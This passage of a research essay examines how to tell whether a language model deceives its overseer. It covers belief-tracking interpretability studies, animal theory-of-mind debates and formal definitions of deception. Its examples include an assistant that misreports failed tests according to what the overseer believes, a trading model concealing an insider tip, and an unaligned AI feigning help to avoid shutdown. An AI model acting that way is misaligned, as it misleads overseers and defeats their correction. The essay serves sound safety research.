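An experiment by Shkolnikov shows how much the wording matters. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B each played a trading system that had received a tip about a merger and then had to say whether it had received non-public information. In one version of the prompt, the manager, Amy, would know only what the report told her about the origin of the trade. In the other, she already knew about the tip. When Amy did not know, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points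 higher in Qwen. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.

A belief variable would produce a difference in this direction. But the sentence that makes Amy aware of the tip also repeats the fact in question, so a model that just answers more accurately after a reminder would shift the same way. Another prompt could repeat the fact while leaving Amy unaware of it.

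### The cue rule

The cue rule agrees with the deceptive algorithm in all three ordinary situations, and looking inside the network helps less than one might hope in telling them apart. The cue rule's internal state that records that the overseer opened the log will act like a belief variable with the value 0. If an experimenter copies this state into a run with b = 0.5, the system reports "failed". A bare cue rule would have no predicted beliefs to swap, but failing to find them proves little, because the experimenter may have looked in the wrong place. A slightly richer cue rule, which used the cue to look up how the overseer would take each report, would have predicted beliefs too.

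To distinguish the cue rule from the deceptive algorithm, the experimenter has to give the overseer the same belief in a different way. If a colleague has told the overseer about the failure, b is 0 even though nobody has opened the log. The deceptive algorithm then outputs "failed" and the cue rule outputs "passed". If the overseer opened the log but misread it as a pass, the deceptive algorithm outputs "passed" and the cue rule outputs "failed".

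Psychologists have argued about this problem in animals since Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", which they defined as imputing mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because imputing them helps to predict behaviour. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched 30-second videotapes of a person in a cage trying to reach bananas. Given two photographs after each tape, she chose the one that showed the solution in 21 of 24 trials.

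Premack and Woodruff considered several simpler explanations for Sarah's success. She could not have succeeded by matching objects in the photographs to those in the videotapes, because every scene contained all of the objects. She might have been completing a sequence of actions familiar from her own life. Or she might have chosen what she would do herself in the person's place, which requires an idea of what the person wants but not of what the person knows. Her choices depended on who the person was, which counts against this last explanation. She chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for her favourite trainer, but only twice out of eight for a man she did not seem to like.

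An assistant could make the same kind of substitution by assuming that the overseer knows whatever the assistant knows. It would then always compute b = 0 and report "failed" to everybody, so its reports would match the honest reporter's.

None of this established that Sarah attributed beliefs to anyone. Premack and Woodruff also tested whether she would expect a four-year-old child to make mistakes that an adult would not, but she chose the correct solution equally often for both. They later realised that the tasks were easy enough for a child of that age. They accepted that association can explain what an animal expects in familiar situations, and thought success would be interesting only if the test differed appreciably from Sarah's past experience.

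Later experiments met the same objection. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes work by Hare and colleagues in which a low-ranking chimpanzee watched someone hide food. The chimpanzee was more likely to go for the food if a dominant chimpanzee had not seen it being hidden. This looks like tracking what a rival knows, but a rule such as "leave food alone if a dominant animal was facing it" would produce the same behavior.

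Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, concluded that research had made no substantial progress in showing that apes have concepts like "want" and "know". Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything …*, argued that the ability to read behaviour explains the results more simply. They added that researchers did not even agree on what it would mean for an animal without language to understand the concept of a mental state. Part of the trouble may be that people, according to *Chimpanzee minds*, take certain behaviours at face value as evidence of mind reading, which makes it their default hypothesis.

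Call and Tomasello, quoted in *The Social Brain Is Not Enough*, rejected the sceptical view that chimpanzees just "learn mindless behavioral rules", but thought that chimpanzees probably do not understand false beliefs. Newer evidence has weakened the second claim. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) discusses a study by Krupenye and colleagues in which great apes passed a false-belief test designed for infants, which records where the subject looks in anticipation. Discover Wildlife reported a similar study led by Fumihiro Kano, in which apes expected a person to search for an object where he had last seen it, even though the apes knew it was no longer there.

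The difference between understanding knowledge and understanding false belief matters for the assistant too. The knowledge rule gives the right report in every column of the table, so none of these reports shows that a system distinguishes an overseer who is wrong from one who has no information. The deceptive algorithm does distinguish them, but the distinction shows only in the beliefs it predicts for the overseer, or in its silence at b = 1 if silence is an option.

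The most useful animal experiments change the evidence from which an animal must infer another's mental state. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* reports the result of one such experiment. Learning what they could see past an unfamiliar barrier would have helped the dogs only if they could apply that knowledge to someone else's view, because they would have had no existing rule about how others behave behind such a barrier.

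*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* suggests that Whiten's idea of an "intervening variable" is the closest thing to a test both sides might accept. Roughly, an animal has such a variable if many cues lead to one internal state, which then guides many actions. Suppose an overseer could learn of the failure in four ways, and three decisions depend on whether they have. Separate rules would need twelve links, one for each combination, but a shared state needs only seven.

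Experimenters can move such a state from one run of a network to another, which they cannot do with a raven. They can take the suspected belief state from a run in which a colleague told the overseer of the failure, and insert it in a run with b = 0.5 to see whether the report becomes "failed". They can also swap the states between colleague runs and log runs, which should make no difference. A sceptic can always extend the cue rule to cover the colleague, the misreading and any later test, but it is hard to see what the sceptic would still be denying if every new route leads to the same internal state, with the same effects on everything the system does.

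### Why the raw score misleads

Suppose an experimenter makes many belief swaps, taking half of the source runs from b = 0 and half from b = 0.5. The algorithm predicts "failed" when the source run has b = 0 and "passed" when it has b = 0.5. The script has no belief variable and outputs "passed" every time, so its IIA, the share of swaps that turn out as predicted, is 50 per cent. Its IIA rises to 67 per cent if the source runs are divided equally between b = 0, 0.5 and 1, and to 90 per cent if only one in ten has b = 0.

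*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues that a higher IIA justifies more confidence in the high-level model as a stand-in for the network. This is true only if the IIA is higher than a system without the algorithm would score on the same pairs.

Keeping only the pairs for which the algorithm predicts a change, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues did, is not always enough. When the base has b = 0.5 and the source has b = 0, the algorithm predicts "failed" and the script gets the swap wrong. When the base has b = 0 and the source has b = 0.5, the algorithm predicts "passed" and the script gets the swap right without changing its output. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, the script again scores 50 per cent. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a better selection, which keeps only pairs for which the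 predicted output differs from the network's output before the swap. The script and the honest reporter both score zero on those pairs.

Some researchers instead use a graded measure of how far a swap closes the gap between the model's scores for two answers. This measure can be high even when the model's answer stays the same. In an example from *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, a swap lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.505 to 0.5025, which counts as about 50 per cent of the full effect although the answer has not changed.

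None of these corrections affects the cue rule, which scores 100 per cent as long as every source run is an ordinary one. It gets every swap from the new routes wrong, but it still scores 90 per cent overall if those swaps make up a tenth of the total, so the new routes need a separate score.

### Does a deceiver have to know the truth?

The algorithm does not record whether the tests failed. If they had passed and the overseer knew nothing, the assistant would make the same calculation and say "passed", which would be true. If they had passed and the overseer wrongly believed they had failed, the assistant would say "failed" to avoid the penalty for disagreeing. This is an algorithm for persuasion, and whether its false reports also count as deception depends on what else the definition requires.

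Under Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone if it meets three conditions. Its behaviour must cause the person to believe a false claim or keep them from believing the truth. The system must represent the claim as false. The behaviour must also result from the system's desire for the person to have the false belief, together with its belief that the behaviour will achieve this. The assistant is not a strategic deceiver under this definition because it does not meet the second condition, as it has no state that represents the tests as having failed.

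*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a weaker condition from Ward and colleagues, who define belief through behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would act differently if it observed that the claim is false. A misinformed teacher who passes on a mistake believes it in this sense, because a correction would change the lesson. The assistant responds the same way whether the tests passed or failed, so it has no such belief about them. If the condition is only that the deceiver lack the belief, the assistant can count as a deceiver and the teacher cannot. But as worded, the condition requires that the deceiver not operate as though the claim were true. The assistant gives the same report it would give if the tests had passed, so it is unclear whether the assistant meets this requirement.

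Under either condition, an investigator has to look for a record of the truth, because without it the assistant can't be distinguished from a system that has honestly misread the log. Such a record is hard to detect when the assistant is lying. Suppose the assistant keeps a record of the test results, and any report that contradicts the record lowers its score by 0.3 to reflect the risk of discovery. When the tests have failed, it now tells the truth at b = 0 and b = 1, but it still lies at b = 0.5, because "passed" scores 0.6 and "failed" scores 0.1. If an experimenter swaps in the record from a run in which the tests passed, the report should change to "passed" at b = 0 and b = 1 but stay the same at b = 0.5, where the assistant already says "passed".

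The same will be true of most deceivers with a fixed aim, since they assert the useful claim whether or not it is true. The record still affects the scores. At b = 0.5, "passed" leads by 0.5 when the record shows that the tests failed, and by 1.1 when it shows that they passed. The record might also affect other actions, such as whether the assistant deletes the log.

With a real language model, an experimenter would usually try to change the record through the prompt. Smith and colleagues warn that the prompt may not change what the model believes about the tests, and may instead lead it to play a role or give it a reason to mislead, which are hard to distinguish from a real change of belief.

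## Do language models represent what others believe?

In the software-testing example, we wrote the belief variable into the algorithm. Whether trained language models contain anything like it is an empirical question. Researchers have studied this question mainly with short stories whose characters know different things. Their results are hard to judge without a standard for what counts as representing a belief.

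### Standards for a belief-like state

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein objected to early claims that probes had found beliefs in language models. Their *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which Thormann summarises, proposes four standards for counting a model's internal states as beliefs. Accuracy means that the states are mostly right on subjects where the model answers competently. Coherence means that they don't contradict one another, so a model that represents a claim as true should represent its negation as false. Uniformity means that similar patterns of activation represent truth across many subjects, so a pattern that works for sentences about geography should also work for chemistry. Use means that the model draws on these states when it produces its answers.

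These standards concern a model's own beliefs about the world, and they need slight changes to apply to a belief variable. If the manager wrongly believes that a trade was clean, an accurate belief variable has to match the manager's belief rather than the facts. Coherence is harder to apply, because people sometimes contradict themselves, and an accurate record of their beliefs would include the contradictions. The use standard applies unchanged, and it is the one that interchange interventions test most directly.

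Thormann's criterion is less demanding. He calls a state belief-like if its function is to cause, together with a desire-like state, behaviour that tends to satisfy the desire when the belief is true. The system has to use the state, but the state need not be uniform and can be quite inaccurate. For example, a chatbot trained to please its users might benefit from believing that every user's idea is genius, and this belief would serve the function training selected it for even though it would often be wrong.

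His other requirement is that belief-like and desire-like states combine freely. A thermostat meets this requirement, but a fixed alarm call does not, because one state both registers the predator and triggers the response. The aim therefore cannot change while the information stays the same. The philosopher Millikan calls such states pushmi-pullyu representations.

A thermostat cannot deceive anyone in Thormann's sense, because it represents only temperatures. To test a language model for this kind of deception, an experiment would have to vary the represented belief and the aim separately, as the swaps in the software-testing example do. Experiments on belief tracking have concentrated on the represented belief.

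### Answers to false-belief stories

The usual behavioural test is the false-belief task, which psychologists use with children. John puts a book in a box, and someone else moves it to a basket. If John did not see the move, he should still think the book is in the box. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 192 short passages of this kind and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two locations as the next word.

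In 14 of the 41 models, the preference shifted reliably with whether John had seen the move. The models averaged 56.4 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50, and the best reached 74.5 per cent. Of 613 people who each read one passage, about 83 per cent answered correctly. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. The main sample excluded closed commercial models and stopped at roughly 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), so these figures probably understate what current frontier models can do.

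Both people and models also favoured the box more when the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". People often say "thinks" when a belief may be false, and a model could learn that association from text without working out what John saw. The effect of wording on people was close to the middle of the range for models, but what John had seen affected people much more than it affected any of the models.

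*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses stories designed to exclude several shortcuts. In one, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint, so Carol should think the cup is blue. The order of the painters varies at random. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed this test and three with about 7 billion passed, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes. One of the smaller models, Pythia-2.8b, mostly repeated whichever colour came last.

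Copying words from the story can inflate a score even more. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, a 3-billion-parameter model got 94 per cent right when the story mentioned only one colour, but 28 per cent when it mentioned two. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a model may also give the classic false-belief answer to a story that merely resembles the classic test, even though the character's belief is true. Correct answers are therefore weak evidence that a model keeps track of beliefs, which is why researchers have turned to models' activations.

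### From probes to swaps

In an early study, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang trained simple probes that could read, from a model's activations, what different agents in a story believed. Altering those activations substantially changed how well the model answered questions about beliefs, so its answers depended on the activations.

Bortoletto and colleagues extended the work to more models in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024). According to van Duijn and colleagues, the study found that belief representations became more reliable with model size and with instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The representation of an all-knowing observer's view was fairly stable, but the representation of a character's belief shifted even with prompt changes that should have made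 no difference. This instability is a problem for uniformity, and it would make it hard to locate a belief variable in one set of prompts and then rely on it in another.

Neither study explained how a model works out what a character believes. Explaining this requires proposing an algorithm and testing its steps.

### How Llama looks up a belief

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) proposed such an algorithm and tested it with interchange interventions. The tests used a set of stories called CausalToM, in which two characters each do something to a different object. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that character has no belief about it.

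The algorithm relies on the way a transformer moves information between tokens. Parts of each layer called attention heads compare a pattern at the current token with patterns at earlier ones, and copy information forward from wherever the match is good. Prakash and colleagues think that Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the model they describe in most detail, uses this to do the following:

1. It labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are second. These labels are called ordering IDs.
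2. At each drink's token, it stores the labels of the character and the object next to the drink's own label.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their labels to the last token of the prompt, finds the drink stored with matching labels, and retrieves that drink's label, "second".
4. It uses this label to find the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call both retrievals lookbacks, with the binding lookback in step 3 and the answer lookback in step 4. In each, the model copies the same label to two places. One copy acts as an address beside the stored information, and the other acts as a pointer at the token where the model will use it. When the pointer matches the address, the model brings the information forward. Storing information this way makes sense for a model that has to read the story before the question.

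To test the answer lookback, the experimenters took the activations at the last token of a source run and put them in a base run. In the base story, Carla believes the cup contains coffee, so the correct answer is "coffee". In the source story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the correct answer is "tea". If the transferred activations already contained the word, the model should answer "tea". If they contained only the label "first", the model should look up the first drink in the base story and answer "beer", which is what Bob put in the bottle and is the answer to neither question.

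Swaps between layers 34 and 52 consistently gave "beer", and swaps after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 cases. The last token therefore holds the label for many layers before it holds the word. Other swaps traced the labels back through the story.

| Activations replaced | Layers at which the swap worked | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects, with the drinks' activations held fixed | 20–34 | "coffee" to "beer" |
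| Both drinks | 33–38 | "coffee" to "beer" |
| Last token | 34–52 | "coffee" to "beer" |
| Last token | after 56 | "coffee" to "tea" |

The swap of both drinks used a source story with the same two sentences in the opposite order. The experimenters replaced the activations for "beer" with those for "beer" in the source story, and did the same for "coffee". The words were identical, so only the information about order could have changed the answer. In the first row, the drinks had to be held fixed. Otherwise, the new labels would spread to both the pointer and the address, which would still match, and the answer would stay "coffee".

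Other stories add a statement about whether one character can observe the other. If Bob can observe Carla, he should know what is in her cup; otherwise, the answer is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues replaced activations from a base story, in which Bob could not observe Carla, with those from a source story in which one character could observe the other. Replacing only the activations for the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to a drink when done between layers 10 and 23. Replacing only those for the question and answer changed it after layer 31.

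Between layers 24 and 31, swapping either set of activations alone did not work, but swapping both did. Prakash and colleagues explain this with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. In those layers, one set of activations contains the address and the other contains the pointer, so changing only one leaves them mismatched. They could not establish exactly what this lookback retrieves, but their results are consistent with it retrieving the observed character's label.

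This is good evidence that the model uses the mechanism to answer, and the experimenters report that it generalises to another set of stories, BigToM. It is less clear how specific the mechanism is to beliefs. The prompt explains that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing, so the model does not have to supply that principle itself. The experimenters also used only items that the model answered correctly, which is reasonable for studying how the model succeeds but leaves open what happens when it gets a belief wrong.

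More importantly, nobody in the CausalToM stories has a false belief. The characters either know what a container holds or have no view about it. Carla believes that the cup contains coffee, and it does, so the first set of swaps might have traced how the model retrieves a fact about the cup rather than Carla's belief. The visibility experiments are more relevant to the criterion, because the answer can change with what Bob could see even when the contents stay the same. But the model could answer those questions using only the knowledge rule from the software-testing example, which distinguishes people who know from people who don't.

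### One store for beliefs and facts

Steele and colleagues gave language models prompts in which a character's belief conflicts with the facts. In a typical prompt, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is red. The model then has to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The researchers used base models, which have had no instruction tuning, from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 families, along with some instruction-tuned versions. Base models needed a few worked examples in the prompt before they could complete both sentences correctly.

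Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a small subspace of activations that controlled the model's answer. They compared asserted beliefs, which the prompt states outright, with derived beliefs, which the model has to infer from what a character saw. A subspace trained on one kind of belief also controlled answers about the other. In the base models, its effect on the other kind was 74 to 97 per cent as large as its effect on the kind it was trained on, while a random subspace had no effect. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model, transfer was less even, at 47 per cent from asserted to derived beliefs and 89 per cent from derived to asserted.

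The result partly fits Whiten's idea of an intervening variable. Different kinds of evidence lead to one internal state, but here that state guides only one kind of action, naming a colour.

When the experimenters changed the text so that the observer saw the other painter, the model's answer about a derived belief changed in about 99 per cent of cases. Adding a sentence about what someone could see almost never changed its answer about an asserted belief. The experimenters changed the prompt rather than the activations, so the results show that answers about derived beliefs depend on visibility but do not locate the step that works them out. Steele and colleagues suggest that a lookback like the one in Llama performs this step.

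GPT-4o mini could also track a change in a character's belief. The prompt stated what colour the character believed an object to be, and then someone repainted it. The model gave the new colour 91 per cent of the time when the character saw the repainting, and the old colour 84 per cent of the time when the character did not. Always repeating the last colour mentioned would have failed the second test.

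Surprisingly, a subspace trained to control the answer about Anna's belief controlled the answer about the real colour almost as well, and vice versa. Steele and colleagues report 89 to 95 per cent transfer, although their average for OLMo-2 is 87 per cent. They got a similar result with materials instead of colours. They conclude that the subspace is a general-purpose value slot, which holds "blue" or "red" without marking whether that is what Anna believes or what is true.

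Yet a probe on the activations for the colour words classified perfectly whether each word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. The activations encode this distinction, but not in the part that controls the answer.

According to Steele and colleagues, another subspace at the end of the question, which they call a router, does separate the two. To find it, they took activations from a sentence describing someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, such as green, and inserted part of them into the base question. The model should answer "green" if this part carried a colour, and "blue", Anna's colour, if it carried only the information that the question was about a belief. The model always answered "blue".

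A second router had the opposite effect, switching the answer from Anna's colour to the real one. The two routers are largely separate, since using the wrong one produced at most 28 per cent of the right one's effect in any model. In one of several checks against a spurious fit, removing a router from an ordinary run ruined the corresponding answers. But another check failed in Qwen, where inserting the belief router into a question already about a belief sometimes disrupted the answer, when it should have changed nothing.

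The value slot may simply hold the word that the model is about to output. Steele and colleagues place the slot and the router at different positions in the text, but they describe swapping the slot at the token where the model answers. If the slot at that token holds only the upcoming word, it will control every kind of answer equally well, and the high transfer is little evidence of how the model stores beliefs. However, the transfer was already high only a quarter of the way through a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where one would not expect the answer to be ready.

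Deception can also require beliefs about beliefs, for example when a model has to consider whether the overseer thinks the model knows about the failed tests. Preliminary experiments in an instruction-tuned Qwen model suggest that the value slot is also used for these nested beliefs. A subspace trained on ordinary beliefs had 90 per cent of its usual effect on answers about what one character thinks another believes. In a different Qwen model, nested questions had a separate router. Each finding comes from a single model.

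### What an unmarked belief means for the criterion

The value slot controls the model's answer about Anna's belief, but it cannot be the belief variable on its own. The criterion requires a belief variable to stay the same when only the facts change, and the slot holds the facts whenever the question is about them. A researcher who looks for Anna's belief by searching for whatever controls the answer will still find the slot. It will seem to pass the test, because replacing "blue" with "red" there makes the model say that Anna thinks the cup is red.

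In the software-testing example, this could make a mistaken system look deceptive. Suppose an experimenter finds a slot that seems to hold what the overseer believes about the tests, inserts "failed", and sees the report change from "passed" to "failed". A deceptive system would report "failed" to an overseer who knew of the failure. But the swap may have changed what the model treats as the actual result, and a mistaken system would then correct its report in the same way. The experimenter would need to check that the swap had not changed the model's answer about what the tests showed.

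The model could still have a belief variable without the mark. On Geiger, Harding and Icard's view, a state gets its content from its role in an algorithm, so the sum in the addition network needs no label identifying it as a sum. "Blue" might likewise count as Anna's belief because of the sentence that put it in the slot and the router that selects it. The belief variable would then be the value the belief router retrieves, and an experimenter would have to study the slot and the router together.

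Constructive abstraction also requires different variables to correspond to separate groups of activations. If Anna's belief and the real colour share a subspace at a single token, they cannot be separate variables there. They could still be separate across the whole text, because the model processes "blue" and "red" at different tokens. The alignment map would then have to specify which tokens to use as well as which subspace.

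Timing may cause more trouble for detecting deception. Steele and colleagues describe the model as re-reading a value from the context when a question calls for it, rather than keeping it in a dedicated store. If this is right, a model may not keep a lasting record of what its overseer believes. It would reconstruct the belief only when something in the text made it relevant, so a search at any other point could find nothing, even in a model that deceives. Researchers would have to intervene while the model was choosing what to report.

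### Separate heads for beliefs and facts

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of separation in smaller models. Mechanist is an AI system that plans and runs experiments on other models to pursue goals set by people. The system studied conflicts between a stated belief and something the model had learned in training. For example, a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model is asked either where the final is or where James thinks it is.

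In Pythia-1B, switching off a single attention head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on questions about the other person's belief from 86 to 34 per cent, but left accuracy on the factual questions at 71 per cent. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy on the factual questions from 78 to 21 per cent. Neither change greatly reduced the model's general ability to predict text. Strengthening whichever heads suited the question raised accuracy by a net 8.8 percentage points in Pythia-1B and 15.3 in a smaller model.

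The separation seems real, but the head in layer 4 may play little part in representing beliefs. In the World Cup example, Los Angeles is the only possible answer in the prompt, so a model can say what James believes by copying it. Steele and colleagues' one-colour stories show how well a small model can do by copying. Copying could also explain why accuracy on questions about James's belief rose to 100 per cent when Mechanist switched off the three heads that support factual answers, since those heads may have been interfering with it. A better test would use stories that mention both places and require the model to infer the belief.

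### Characters and overseers

Of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, use has the strongest evidence. Swaps change answers about beliefs in ways that a specific algorithm predicts, and in Llama some of the new answers would be wrong for both original stories. There is some evidence of uniformity. The router that Steele and colleagues trained on the word "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", but they tested this in only one model, and their stories are almost entirely about the colours and materials of objects. Coherence has received less attention. Steele and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether the states they found are beliefs.

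These results would matter more for deception if they concerned an overseer, someone the model addresses rather than a character it reads about. The stories usually state what the characters saw or believe, but a prompt may never describe what an overseer knows, so the model would have to infer it from the conversation or the overseer's job. The model might use the same mechanism for this as for Anna and Carla, but these experiments do not test that.

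These experiments also prompt the model for beliefs directly. The router responds to phrases such as "Anna thinks". When Steele and colleagues left the phrase out and had the model complete "The cup is", it usually gave the real colour. A request for a report on the tests also contains no such phrase, so a model writing the report may retrieve the test results without retrieving what the overseer thinks of them.

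Even if a deceptive assistant does retrieve the overseer's belief, it has to use that belief differently. In the stories, the model only has to state Carla's belief. A deceptive assistant would use the overseer's belief to predict the effect of each possible report, and might never mention it. The experiments also test only half of Thormann's requirement, because the model's task in the stories is always to answer correctly. They show that changing the represented belief changes the answer, but not that the same belief would lead to a different output if the model had a different aim.

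van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar gap between what models can say about other people's beliefs and what they do with that information. The ability may be missing, a model may have it but not use it unprompted, or its representations of belief may have no connection to the way it selects actions. Prompts that make a model consider other people's views first can improve its behaviour, which favours the second explanation but does not rule out the third. The decisive experiment, in their view, would alter a represented belief while a model was playing a game such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have to reason about what the others know without anyone asking them to. As far as they knew, nobody had done this.

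## Choosing an output for its effect on someone's belief

A model could predict exactly what its overseer will conclude from a report and still choose the report for some other reason. Suppose an assistant must sum up a failed test run in one line. It picks a line because it is the shortest accurate one, and predicts that a hurried overseer will misread it as a pass. The misreading is a foreseen side effect. If the assistant had picked the same line because the overseer would misread it, it would be deceiving the overseer, even though the words and the prediction would be the same.

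The two assistants behave differently when the predicted effect changes. If the overseer turns out to be a careful reader, the first assistant still has a reason to choose the line, because it is short, but the second has lost its reason and should look for a different line. Both assistants predict a belief, but only the second one's report depends on that prediction, so an experimenter who swaps in a different predicted belief should be able to change the second assistant's report but not the first one's.

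### Reasons for acting in a war game

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a similar test to define intention. A structural causal game is a causal model whose variables represent agents' decisions, the payoffs (utilities) that each agent tries to maximise, and chance events.

In the paper's main example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and knows which. The signaller either defends or retreats. A target sees this choice, but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and nothing otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if the target does not attack. It also earns 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

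In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. Neither can do better by changing its policy alone. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because the target would then attack.

In the behavioural sense mentioned earlier, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim to be true and would act differently if it knew the claim to be false. Philosophers call this acceptance and distinguish it from belief proper. The target never attacks, just as it would not attack a signaller it knew to be strong, but it would attack one it knew to be weak. In this sense, it believes that the signaller is strong, and it is wrong one time in ten.

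An agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for deciding as it did. The test is whether the agent would still make the same decision if the effect were already guaranteed. A weak signaller defends in order to prevent an attack, because if the target were never going to attack, the signaller would get 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending.

Deception combines the two. The signaller deceives the target about a claim if:

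1. the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision;
2. the target believes the claim, and the claim is false;
3. the signaller does not believe the claim.

A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions. It meets the third because it would defend whether it was strong or weak, so it does not act on the claim that it is strong.

The definition excludes two kinds of accident. In one example, a submarine crew sends another crew the true location of a minefield, but noise corrupts the message. The sender meant to influence the other crew's decision but did not intend to give them a false belief. In the other example, a tennis umpire mistakenly calls a ball in and the player believes it. This case does not meet the third condition because the umpire believed the call too.

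Acceptance is a rather coarse notion of belief, as the war game shows. Since the signaller always defends, seeing it defend gives the target no new information, and a sensible target remains 90 per cent sure that the signaller is strong. We might ordinarily say that the target made a reasonable bet and lost. The weak signaller has withheld the retreat that would have revealed its weakness, which is closer to concealment than to planting a false belief. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that an all-or-nothing notion of belief may measure deception less precisely than a continuous one.

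More importantly for the criterion, the first condition concerns the target's decision, and nothing in the definition requires the signaller to represent what the target thinks. The dog that whines at the door would probably count as a deceiver. It whines to get the door opened and would not whine if the door were already open. It whines whether or not it needs the toilet, and its owner acts as though it does. Ward and colleagues chose a behavioural definition to avoid the contentious question of whether AI systems have a theory of mind, and they warn that an agent's behaviour may not be enough to identify its beliefs and intentions.

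Their earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), also does not use the concept of intention. It describes a game in which an AI is equally likely to be aligned with a human's wishes or not. The AI gains 1 for acting according to its type and loses 1 otherwise. It also gains 10 if the human leaves it running or loses 10 if the human shuts it down. If the human shuts down any AI that refuses to help, an unaligned AI scores 9 by helping and −9 by refusing, so it helps.

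Under the 2022 definition, this AI has an incentive to deceive the human about its type. Roughly, this is because its best policy influences what the human does, and if the human could see its type, the AI would lose this influence and the human would act differently. These conditions don't depend on why the AI chose its policy, so they also cover side effects. In one of the paper's examples, an AI has an incentive to deceive a human as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions. The 2023 definition requires intention, which separates side effects from effects that an agent wants.

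### Wanting someone to believe something false

Thormann holds that a deceiver aims to influence the recipient's belief rather than their decision. His definition has three clauses: the behaviour makes someone believe a false claim p, or keeps them from concluding that p is false; the system represents p as false; and the behaviour results from a desire that the person believe p and a belief that the behaviour will achieve this.

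The two states in the third clause correspond to the goal and the predicted belief in the software-testing assistant. They must also work together in the way they are supposed to function, which excludes accidents. Suppose a model's desire to mislead someone disrupted its calculations, and the resulting garbled answer happened to mislead them. The desire would have caused the false belief, but not in the way that desires normally cause behaviour.

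The first clause makes success part of the definition. If the second and third clauses hold but the person isn't convinced, or p turns out to be true, Thormann calls the case attempted strategic deception.

The clauses sort several cases that look alike from outside.

| Case | Wants the recipient to believe p | Expects the output to bring this about | Takes p to be false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
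| Teacher | Yes | Yes | No | Teaching |
| Honest persuader | Yes | Yes | No | Persuasion |
| Poker bluff that works | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deception |
| Poker bluff that fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attempted deception |
| Short summary that the overseer will misread | No | Yes | Yes | Foreseen side effect |
| Flattery learned as a habit | No | No | Sometimes | Conditioned response |

The teacher and the honest persuader have the same entries because neither believes p is false. They differ in what they would do if they learned that it was. The teacher wants the pupil to believe whatever is true, and so would change the lesson. The persuader wants the listener to believe p in particular, and could remain honest only by ceasing to argue for it. A persuader who carried on would become a deceiver, even though the aim and methods were the same. An experimenter could look for this difference in a model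 by altering its record of whether p is true and checking whether it still argues for p.

Bluffing is a less clear case than the table suggests. A player may fold because a strong hand seems too likely to risk the money, without believing that the bluffer has one. The bluff may still qualify under the second half of the first clause if it kept the opponent from concluding that the hand was weak. The case is simpler on Ward and colleagues' account, since a player who folds is acting as though the hand were strong.

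### An agent that ignores its influence on others

If deception requires choosing outputs for their effect on other people, a designer might try to build an agent that cannot choose outputs this way. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a 2021 Alignment Forum post, proposes such an agent. The post starts from the premise that nobody has a definition of deception good enough to forbid only deception, so it may be easier to forbid something broader that includes it.

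Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the action with the best expected effects according to its causal model of the world. Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) modifies this model before each decision. The agent cuts the last link in every path from its own action to another agent's decision or to one of its own future decisions. It then replaces each cut link with a fixed prior expectation about its own action, so its predictions of those decisions are the same whatever it does.

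In the software-testing example, the assistant would predict the same belief after "passed" as after "failed". The penalty for contradicting the overseer would also disappear if it represents how the overseer will react. The two reports would then score equally, so the assistant would have no reason to prefer the true one or the false one.

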